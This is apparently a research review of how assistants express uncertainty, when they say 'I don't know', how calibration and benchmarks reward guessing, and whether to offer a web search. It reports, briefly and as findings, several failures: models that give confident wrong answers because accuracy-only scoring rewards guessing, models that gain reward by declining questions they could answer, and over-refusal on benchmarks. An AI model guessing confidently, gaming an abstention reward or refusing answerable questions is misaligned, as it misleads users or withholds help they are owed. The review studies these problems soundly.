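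In this example, a hedge helps only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right, because acting on a wrong answer and ignoring a right one count as equally bad. With a question about a drug dose, acting on a wrong answer could be much worse, so it would make sense to hedge at a lower risk of error. An unnecessary hedge also does less harm if users check the answer instead of ignoring it. That is probably why first-person hedges on right answers reduced the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' participants by only three percentage points.

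The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI can be before random hedging does more harm than good. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so the two effects cancel out if the AI is right about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the figure is about 57%. These estimates come from eight questions, and people might respond differently to hedges from a better system. Still, random hedging looked unusually good because the system was wrong half the time, and a more accurate assistant would have to choose more carefully when to hedge.

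### Matching the words to the confidence

A language model's internal calculations partly indicate which of its answers are weak, but its ordinary wording conveys little of this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap using text in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, which participants could not see.

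One of their measures was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. These people also generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, which left plenty of room for overestimation.

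In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". With all three models, participants' confidence rose at each step. It also rose with the length of the explanation. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons, while the long ones typically had 64 to 115 words. Yet people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 for the shortest replies). A long justification may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge.

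Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two happened to match, so no participant used a system whose wording always matched. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give people a better one, but Kim and colleagues' participants could look for one, which may explain why hedging improved their answers. A driver who hears "I'm not sure" has fewer options, although the warning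 might still persuade them not to make the trip.

### If everything comes with a warning

An assistant that hedges every answer doesn't help users judge which answers are likely to be wrong. In the example above, a user who hears a well-placed hedge learns that the risk of error is 80% instead of the usual 20%. If the assistant hedged all 100 answers, the risk after a hedge would be the usual 20%.

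The objection is right about individual answers, but a constant warning could still lower people's confidence in all the answers. That would help if they were too confident to begin with, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants were. Kim and colleagues' random hedges seem to have had this effect. It is unclear whether the benefit would last through weeks of use, because people might stop noticing the hedges or decide that they are unrelated to accuracy. Some participants had already decided they were unrelated after eight questions. One thought the system expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

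Research on language models has more often found that they express too little doubt than too much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises studies in which models rarely hedged, used hedging words inconsistently, and reported confidence averaging 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models did. Adding hedges would be informative if they matched the model's internal uncertainty. Ji et al. (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, adjusted how much doubt a model expressed as it answered, and reduced confident false statements in short answers by about 30%.

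### Do other studies agree?

In a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players work out which words a clue refers to, with written advice from a language model. Advice that expressed "medium" uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than advice that expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

But "medium" here meant plain text, so *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes the finding on satisfaction as a preference for plain advice over advice with added hedges or "boosters", words that express extra certainty. Steyvers and colleagues' medium level, "I am somewhat sure", does express doubt. The finding on trust hardly conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues, whose participants were also more willing to use a system that gave plain answers than one that said "I'm not sure".

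The results conflict on performance, since hedges improved people's medical answers but not their Codenames play. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this. A doubtful user can look up the answer to a medical question, whereas a Codenames player has to interpret a clue and can do little with a warning except guess again. Kim and colleagues' system was also wrong half the time, so distrusting it was unusually helpful.

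A closer follow-up to Kim and colleagues' experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), also found no gain in accuracy. Its 192 participants received eight difficult medical questions with written AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw a bar and a percentage showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. They were correct 61.7% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 65.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They were no less confident in the AI, but slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 compared with 4.25 out of 5). Marking individual words as uncertain raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

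The follow-up does not overturn the earlier result, because it changed both the form of the doubt and its source. The scores came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores often indicate too much confidence when the answer is wrong. With only 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. It does show that information about uncertainty can fail to help, or even increase reliance, when it takes a different form from "I'm not sure".

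In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, people's own descriptions of their confidence, such as "very likely", distinguished their correct choices from their incorrect ones more reliably than percentages did. This is encouraging for voice assistants, which can fit a phrase into an answer more easily than a chart.

However, words of confidence may have different effects in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested bilingual people on written trivia answers. Participants relied on strongly worded answers about 66% of the time in English, 79% in Japanese, and between 54% and 62% in French and German. An assistant that translates its hedges and assurances word for word could therefore encourage more reliance in one language than in another.

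Outside the laboratory, hedging can lower trust without any clear benefit. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI tool that estimated their earnings. Drivers who saw a range of possible earnings with hedges reported less day-to-day trust than those who saw only the range (2.77 vs. 3.52). The paper suggests that hedging made the tool's errors more noticeable. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared in a survey taken before the drivers used the tool (3.37 vs. 4.18). The hedges may have made the tool sound less useful.

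### Doubt in the voice

A voice assistant can express doubt through its tone as well as its words. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), a study of people's reactions to voice assistant errors, found that the main source of confusion was often Alexa's definitive tone, which made people slower to realise that an answer was wrong. The paper proposes that an assistant should vary its voice according to its confidence, as people do.

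According to the research reviewed in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), speakers sound more confident when they talk faster and louder, use a lower or falling pitch, and make fewer and shorter pauses. The same cues work in synthetic speech. An assistant could slow down and let its pitch rise when giving a closing time that may be wrong. Saying "I'm not sure, but" in its usual brisk, falling tone could undermine the hedge.

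A voice assistant might also sound doubtful by accident. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists a slow response among the usual signs of doubt in human speech. An assistant may be slow because of a poor connection or a long search, neither of which makes the answer less reliable, but a listener could mistake the delay for hesitation.

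Tone is an imperfect guide to a speaker's certainty, even when the speaker is human. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, asked speakers how certain they were and had a panel of listeners judge the same recordings. The two ratings often disagreed. Listeners also have prejudices unrelated to the answer. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites research in which people found speakers of African American English less credible than speakers of General American English. An assistant's accent could therefore affect how listeners interpret its expressions of doubt.

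Designers could add "uh" and "um" as well. The review *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) notes that these fillers can make synthetic speech sound more natural and might help an assistant express doubt. But they can also encourage people to attribute human traits to a machine.

A voice's sound may affect people's impressions more than their decisions. *Voicing Uncertainty* describes an economic game in which different voices made no significant difference to how much people invested, possibly because the players could also judge their partner by its behaviour. If the same is true of assistants, a doubtful tone may matter most in the first few exchanges, before users have seen how often the assistant is right.

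## Whether an assistant can tell when it does not know

An assistant's "I don't know" helps the user only if it usually replaces a wrong answer. Users can't easily judge whether it does, because they rarely find out what the assistant would have said instead. Researchers therefore have to test the assistant on questions they already know the answers to. The tests described here were all in text, on the kind of language model that now supplies many assistants' answers.

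### Two kinds of error

An assistant makes a needless admission when it says "I don't know" to a question it would have got right, and misses an admission when it gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". Suppose an assistant would get 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong if it answered them all. If it says "I don't know" to 25 of them, of which it would have got 20 wrong, it makes 5 needless admissions and misses 10.

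| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Says "I don't know" | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The assistant now gets 65 of its 75 answers right, which is 86.7%. It has made 5 needless admissions and missed 10.

A more cautious assistant would less often answer when it should admit it doesn't know, but it would more often say "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly. The added caution would also lower user satisfaction, since Nahar and colleagues found that users were less satisfied with no answer than with a false one. To reduce both errors at once, the assistant needs a better estimate of which of its answers are unreliable.

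### Calibration

Such an estimate is well calibrated if the assistant is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure, 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. The table shows two imaginary assistants that each give 100 answers at each level of confidence.

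| Stated confidence | Right answers, calibrated assistant | Right answers, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 65 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. The overconfident assistant's gaps are 15, 20 and 25 points, so its error is 20 points.

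Good calibration alone doesn't let an assistant identify which questions it should decline. An assistant that gets 70% of its answers right and always says it is 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The overconfident assistant in the table overstates its confidence throughout, but it is right more often when it says 90% than when it says 50%, so a developer could have it decline the questions where its confidence is lowest. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones when they compared models' confidence with readers' estimates.

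In a later version of their paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all right.

### Why models guess

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that this stage produces errors even if the collection contains none. Their proof compares writing a true statement with an apparently easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones when half are valid and half are random errors. A model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate at sorting. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when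 there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities match its training text.)

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no way to tell the true date from the other 364. Sorting true statements from false ones is then close to tossing a coin, with an error rate near 50%, and the minimum rate of false statements approaches 100%. For facts like this, which follow no pattern, the model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The closing time of one Taco Bell branch is probably more like an obscure birthday than like the name of a capital city, which the training text mentions many times.

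Later training is supposed to correct these errors, and a model can always avoid them by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers improve and select them using tests that score only accuracy. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". In the worked example, the assistant that admits ignorance scores 65 and the one that answers everything scores 70.

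Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but its grading scale could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
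| GPT-5-mini, usual question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the usual questions, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The two GPT-5-mini rows suggest that roughly nine in ten of its admissions of ignorance were justified, because when told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions but got only about 6 points more right. It still gave more wrong answers when it should have admitted ignorance than it gave right answers.

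### Changing the score

Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should say "I don't know" in the second case.

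With a penalty of just 1 point, the cautious assistant in the worked example scores 55 and the one that always answers scores 40.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and gave no final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

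| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer who cared only about that score would leave the check out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty tested.

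The argument is convincing that these tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. Users' ratings can also reward a false answer over an admission of not knowing, and changing the tests would not alter that. Models also don't always respond well when told the stakes. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering no questions.

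Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how confident an assistant must be before it answers. A developer could set this threshold in the assistant's hidden instructions, but a level that suits questions about closing times would be too low for questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues also concede that scoring replies as right, wrong or unanswered leaves out hedged answers.

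OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with better models and web search, because some questions have no available answer.

### Teaching a model to hold back

Developers can train a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can score well by declining questions it could have answered.

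Instructions can also change when an existing model abstains. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a method that states the payoffs and asks the model for its confidence, without retraining it. Some of the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offer 1 point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% sure. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from answering when it should have declined, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

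*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before replying, internally represented whether a problem was solvable but often failed to abstain when it wasn't. Better detection of ignorance would not by itself correct this failure to abstain.

### Older test results

*AbstentionBench* found something similar in 2025 with 20 models and more than 35,000 questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked an essential detail. For example, a user gave the dose of a drug per kilogram and asked how much to give their dog, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On questions they should have declined to answer, two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built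 from. They often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite answer.

This partly supports Kalai and colleagues. The researchers followed one family of models through training and found that abstention worsened in the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. That reward resembles an accuracy test, but it acts on the model directly, whereas a test acts through a developer's choice of which model to release. The researchers also found that an instruction describing when to abstain helped, without significantly increasing needless abstentions.

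Excessive caution was the more obvious problem for some models in another 2025 test. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-405B declined 56.77% of the questions and got 26.84% of the rest wrong, the lowest error rate of the 13. GPT-4o declined 4.13% and got 45.15% of the rest wrong.

Bang and colleagues counted every refusal as needless because they assumed that the models had seen Wikipedia in training. But a model can fail to retain what was in its training text, so Llama's rate of needless refusals was at most 56.77% and probably lower. GPT-4o got more questions right overall (52.59% against Llama's 31.62%), so it scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty. Llama scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one.

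### Current models

Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as health, law and software engineering. It scores models from −100 to 100, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best models scored only slightly above zero when the first version appeared a year earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The comparison probably understates the improvement, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

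Artificial Analysis also reports an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. In the worked example it would be 10 out of 35, or 29%, although only 10% of all questions received a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. An assistant that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. An earlier version of the results page listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

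Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, at 68%, but was not the best at avoiding wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong and gave no full answer to the remaining 37% or so. Carbon would mislead users much less often, but these figures don't show how often it said it didn't know when it could have answered correctly. Finding out would require making it guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

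Facts that change are a separate difficulty. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers to the 22 questions it analysed were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. An assistant that learned last year's closing time may give it with high confidence every time. Comparing two of its answers would not catch the mistake, because both would be out of date. The assistant would have to look up closing times however sure it was.

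### What developers' rules require

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec. Kalai and colleagues, citing the December 2025 version, summarise its position as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The usual accuracy tests conflict with this ranking because they give a wrong answer and no answer the same score.

Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague, and it does leave open the main design decision, which is how sure an assistant should be before it answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of the reward for a right one, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 20% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Both policies fit the ranking, but an assistant following the first would guess freely, while one following the second would often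 say "I don't know".

### When the assistant mishears

A voice assistant has to turn speech into words before it can answer, and text-based tests leave this step out. Suppose someone asks when the Taco Bell on Glenwood closes, and the assistant hears "Linwood". It may find the right closing time for the Linwood branch and be justifiably sure of it, but the user still gets a wrong answer because they asked about a different branch.

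Even occasional mishearing would cancel much of the benefit of saying "I don't know" at the right times. If the assistant in the worked example misheard one question in ten, regardless of difficulty, and answered the wrong question each time, the accuracy of its answers would fall from 86.7% to 78%. Answering twice and comparing the results would not help if both answers were based on the same misheard words. Mishearing can also lead the assistant to say "I don't know" to an easy question, because the garbled version has no answer.

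The assistant needs to estimate separately whether it heard the question correctly and whether its answer is right. If it is unsure what it heard, it should ask the user to repeat the question. When it answers, it can include the key detail it heard, as in "The Taco Bell on Linwood closes at 11:30." A user who meant a different street can then notice the mistake before setting off, which "It closes at 11:30" would not reveal.

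## The offer to search and what it costs

Asking "Shall I search?" after "I don't know" gives the user a next step and lets them decide whether to take it. An assistant can provide either benefit without the other. If it says "I don't know, let me check", it moves things along without giving the user a say. If it says "I don't know, try the restaurant's website", the user can decide what to do but has to look up the answer themselves.

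The offer delays the search, because the user first has to listen to a question and answer it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how many users would say no, and on how much those users would mind if the assistant searched without asking.

### No direct test in speech

A proper test would have people ask a voice assistant questions aloud, and would compare the full "I don't know, shall I search?" exchange with a guess, a plain "I don't know" and a search that starts without asking. There appears to be no published experiment like this.

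In *Bridging the Cognitive Gap*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied trust in a voice assistant, but they did not study the exchange "I don't know, shall I search?" They built a chatbot for a retirement community in the Pacific Northwest that answered questions from the community's event calendar. Residents could speak their questions and press a button to hear the replies. The researchers evaluated the chatbot in a 90-minute workshop that began with half an hour of teaching on what language models can and cannot do.

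Among the 25 residents who completed the surveys, understanding of why the chatbot gave certain answers rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its transparency rose by 0.87. General trust in AI rose less, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Several residents said they would not rely on an answer they couldn't check against the original source. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't separate the effect of the teaching from that of using the chatbot. The chatbot responded to medical questions by stating its limits and suggesting professional help, but this was a safety refusal, and Chen and colleagues did not measure residents' reactions to it.

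The closest evidence on voice assistants that ask before acting comes from meetings. In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) built an agent that joined Zoom discussions of a research paper and spoke up when people misstated a fact or couldn't find one. In one part of each session, the agent spoke as soon as there was a gap in the conversation. In the next part, it raised a virtual hand and waited for the session leader to say "Go ahead, agent."

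The 23 participants rated the agent as less intrusive when it raised its hand (4.70 out of 5, where higher means less intrusive) than when it simply spoke (3.57). Ten preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech, and eight said it depended. Oh et al. describe this as a preference for raising a hand, though fewer than half of the participants chose it. Everyone experienced the direct version first, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the agent.

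Asking also had drawbacks. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, and a tenth of waits lasted more than 50 seconds. Nine requests expired because nobody responded within a minute. In another nine cases, someone stated the fact while the agent was still waiting, so it repeated what the group had just heard.

Asking first was probably more important in these meetings than it is for a voice assistant, because the agent was interrupting people who had not spoken to it. Someone who asks a voice assistant a question has already invited it to help.

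### What people want after "I don't know"

Studies of written replies give more evidence of what users want to hear after an assistant admits it doesn't know. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study of AVA, an AI research tool that uses World Bank reports to answer policy questions. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part. If AVA finds too little evidence for an answer, it says it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests ways to rephrase the question.

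Most of the 20 interviewees welcomed this. One said "I don't know" was "half of the answer", and several took it as a sign of a gap in the research. But another said it "sounds so rude" and would have preferred something like "do you mean?" Another said that if AVA kept saying it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

Several interviewees wanted more help with what to do next. One had received information about the wrong part of the world and thought AVA should have asked for a year, a specific mineral or a government agency to narrow the search. Others wanted it to direct them to web results or other AI tools. AVA was already supposed to suggest a way forward, so perhaps its suggestions were too vague to act on. If so, "Shall I check the restaurant's website?" would be a better offer than "Would you like to try something else?"

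AVA initially had only about 50 reports and declined to answer between 40% and 70% of queries. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate fell below 10% and stayed there. Karnatak and colleagues had not changed how much evidence AVA needed to answer, so the fall came from the larger collection. They argue that users see "I don't know" as a limitation when it is frequent, but as a sign of caution once it becomes rare.

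That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The study had no version of AVA that guessed, and the researchers did not compare interviews from before and after the expansion. Of the 118 users who completed the final survey, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy, but AVA also cited the page behind each claim and drew on an institution that many users already trusted. The people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more enthusiastic than most users, since 73% of users never returned for a second session.

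For a voice assistant, the ability to search is like having the larger collection. An assistant that often says "I don't know" may gain more from looking things up than from apologising more gracefully.

Karnatak and colleagues propose that a tool like AVA should explain why it can't answer, recommend a type of tool that might, and write a better question for the user to paste into it. They have not tested the idea. They warn that a bad answer from the second tool could damage trust in the first. Users can't paste a question by voice, so a voice assistant would have to run the search itself. If the result is wrong, the user is even more likely to blame the assistant.

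*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared ways for a language model to turn down a request. One of its two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests its policies restricted. Participants found a brief denial without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated denials that diverted them to something else.

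An offer to search should do at least as well, because it keeps to the user's original question. But Wester and colleagues measured what people thought of the denials, and a user can appreciate a suggestion without following it or trusting the assistant more.

Partial help may also be better than none. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate replies to potentially harmful requests, and the best approach was to give general information without actionable details. Those replies were safety refusals, so the result may not apply when an assistant doesn't know the answer. The assistant could still say something like "I don't have tonight's hours, but that branch usually closes at 11:30" before offering to look them up.

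### Asking, announcing or using a screen

Besides asking first, an assistant can search at once and say so, or send the results to a screen. The table compares the three.

| | Ask first | Search at once and say so | Send results to a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Question, reply and search | Search only | Search, then time to read |
| Extra turns | One each for assistant and user | None | None |
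| Privacy | User can refuse before the search | Search starts before the user can object | Search starts before the user can object |
| Control | User decides whether to search | User can interrupt | User chooses which result to read |
| Hands-free use | Works if the user can say "yes" aloud | Works | Fails |

In *I don't know, but I found these results*, Perrigo (2023) describes being annoyed by Google Assistant's use of a screen. For several months, a Nest Hub, Google's smart speaker with a display, had answered Perrigo's questions with the words in the title, followed by an ordinary page of Google results in tiny print. When Perrigo asked how late the department store Kohl's was open, the device showed a picture of Kohl's. Perrigo wanted to listen to the answer while looking at something else, and could have searched more easily on a laptop.

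The complaint comes from one writer, who quotes another user saying much the same, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. But it illustrates how an assistant can say it doesn't know and run a search without helping, because the user still has to find the answer among the results, which is most of the work. Siri did something similar in the 2020 cancer screening test, when it gave web pages and no spoken answer.

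Screens can also be awkward for older users. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study had trouble with scrolling and double-clicking, and those aged 80 or older found the chatbot harder to use than those in their seventies did. A screen works better as a supplement to speech, with the assistant reading out the closing time and displaying the page it came from.

If the assistant searches at once, it has to fill the pause. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) describes voice agents that keep talking while a slower model works on the answer. For a short search, saying "let me check" may be enough. The user then also knows that the assistant is looking something up, and is less likely to mistake the delay for hesitation.

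When the assistant asks before searching, it may also mishear the user's reply. For *Situated Understanding of Older Adults’ Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded how older people used Alexa in 15 homes over four weeks. Participants who tried to correct an error often made it worse, because their corrections didn't address the original misunderstanding. An offer to search could go wrong in the same way if the assistant has misheard the question and the user just says "yes".

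Repeating the key detail before a search helps, as it does in an answer. Asking "Shall I look up the Taco Bell on Linwood?" lets the user correct the street before the search starts. "Let me check the Taco Bell on Linwood" works almost as well, as long as the user can interrupt.

Interrupting an assistant is technically feasible. Oh and colleagues had a person talk over their agent in 54 trials, and it stopped speaking in 51, usually within about half a second. So a user could keep some control without answering a question each time. But interrupting doesn't protect their privacy, because the assistant may have sent the query before they object.

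### What current assistants do

According to Apple, if Siri determines that ChatGPT would help with a request, it asks whether the user wants to use it, and it always asks before sending ChatGPT a photo or file. The reason is privacy, and Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* says that users control when ChatGPT is used. Siri is therefore asking permission to share the request with another company. The question may not mean that Siri lacks an answer, although it sounds similar to "I don't know, shall I search?"

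Some users find the question tiresome. In *Siri's persistent request for ChatGPT usage in finding answers* (2024), a post on Apple's support forum, one user wrote that Siri should "just find the correct answer" and stop asking how. Opinions were mixed on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. In *Using ChatGPT* (2024), a discussion there about having ChatGPT describe pictures, one person was glad that Siri asked before sending anything, while another wanted to be able to turn the question off for photos as well as text.

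*Search the web or Use ChatGPT with Siri* (2025) is a complaint from a user who had turned off the prompt, then found that Siri ended the conversation if ChatGPT was unavailable instead of offering to search the web. The user also disliked having to press buttons in the middle of a spoken exchange and would have been happy to say "Search the web" instead. These complaints are isolated, but both faults are avoidable. An assistant that asks a question aloud should accept a spoken answer, and it should still be able to try another source when the one it has permission to use is unavailable.

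Whether users can turn off confirmation for requests to ChatGPT now depends on their version of Siri. Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* describes a "Confirm Requests" setting that users can switch off. Christoffel's *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (2026) reports that Apple launched a new version, Siri AI, with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026. According to OpenAI, Siri AI users can't turn off confirmation.

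Chatbots usually decide for themselves whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies on the same 1,000 written prompts, half of them from conversations in which ChatGPT had originally searched the web. When a model searched, the researchers also collected its answer to the same prompt with search disabled. Another AI model then rated the factual accuracy of both answers from 1 to 5.

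| Model | Prompts searched, out of 1,000 | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Searching improved accuracy for three of the models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often. Its answers became more complete with search but slightly less accurate and relevant. The drop in accuracy is too small to support a firm conclusion. When the researchers compared 30 of the AI accuracy ratings with human ones, only 67% were within a point of each other. All four models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may search differently.

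When the models chose not to search, their answers scored higher, between 3.85 and 4.42. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at recognising when they don't need to search. Another possible explanation is that those prompts were easier. The researchers did not make the models search on those prompts, so the results don't show whether searching would have improved the answers.

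Developers can use written instructions to influence whether a model searches, but only partly. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat still searched on only 169. One assistant could therefore look up an answer that another gives from memory, and a listener would not know which had happened unless the assistant said so.

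### When a search is worth it

A calculation shows when an assistant should answer from memory, search or say it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one -3 and no answer 0. A search gives the right answer 90% of the time, but the delay subtracts 0.1 points.

If the remembered answer has probability *p* of being right, answering from memory earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points. That is better than saying nothing when *p* is above 75%, as with the 3-point penalty in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. Searching earns an average of 0.9 − (3 × 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.5 points, so memory is better than searching only when 4*p* − 3 > 0.5, or *p* is above 87.5%.

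| Chance that the remembered answer is right | Answer from memory | Say "I don't know" and stop | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore search, even though answering from memory would be better than giving no answer. With these numbers, it should never say "I don't know" and stop.

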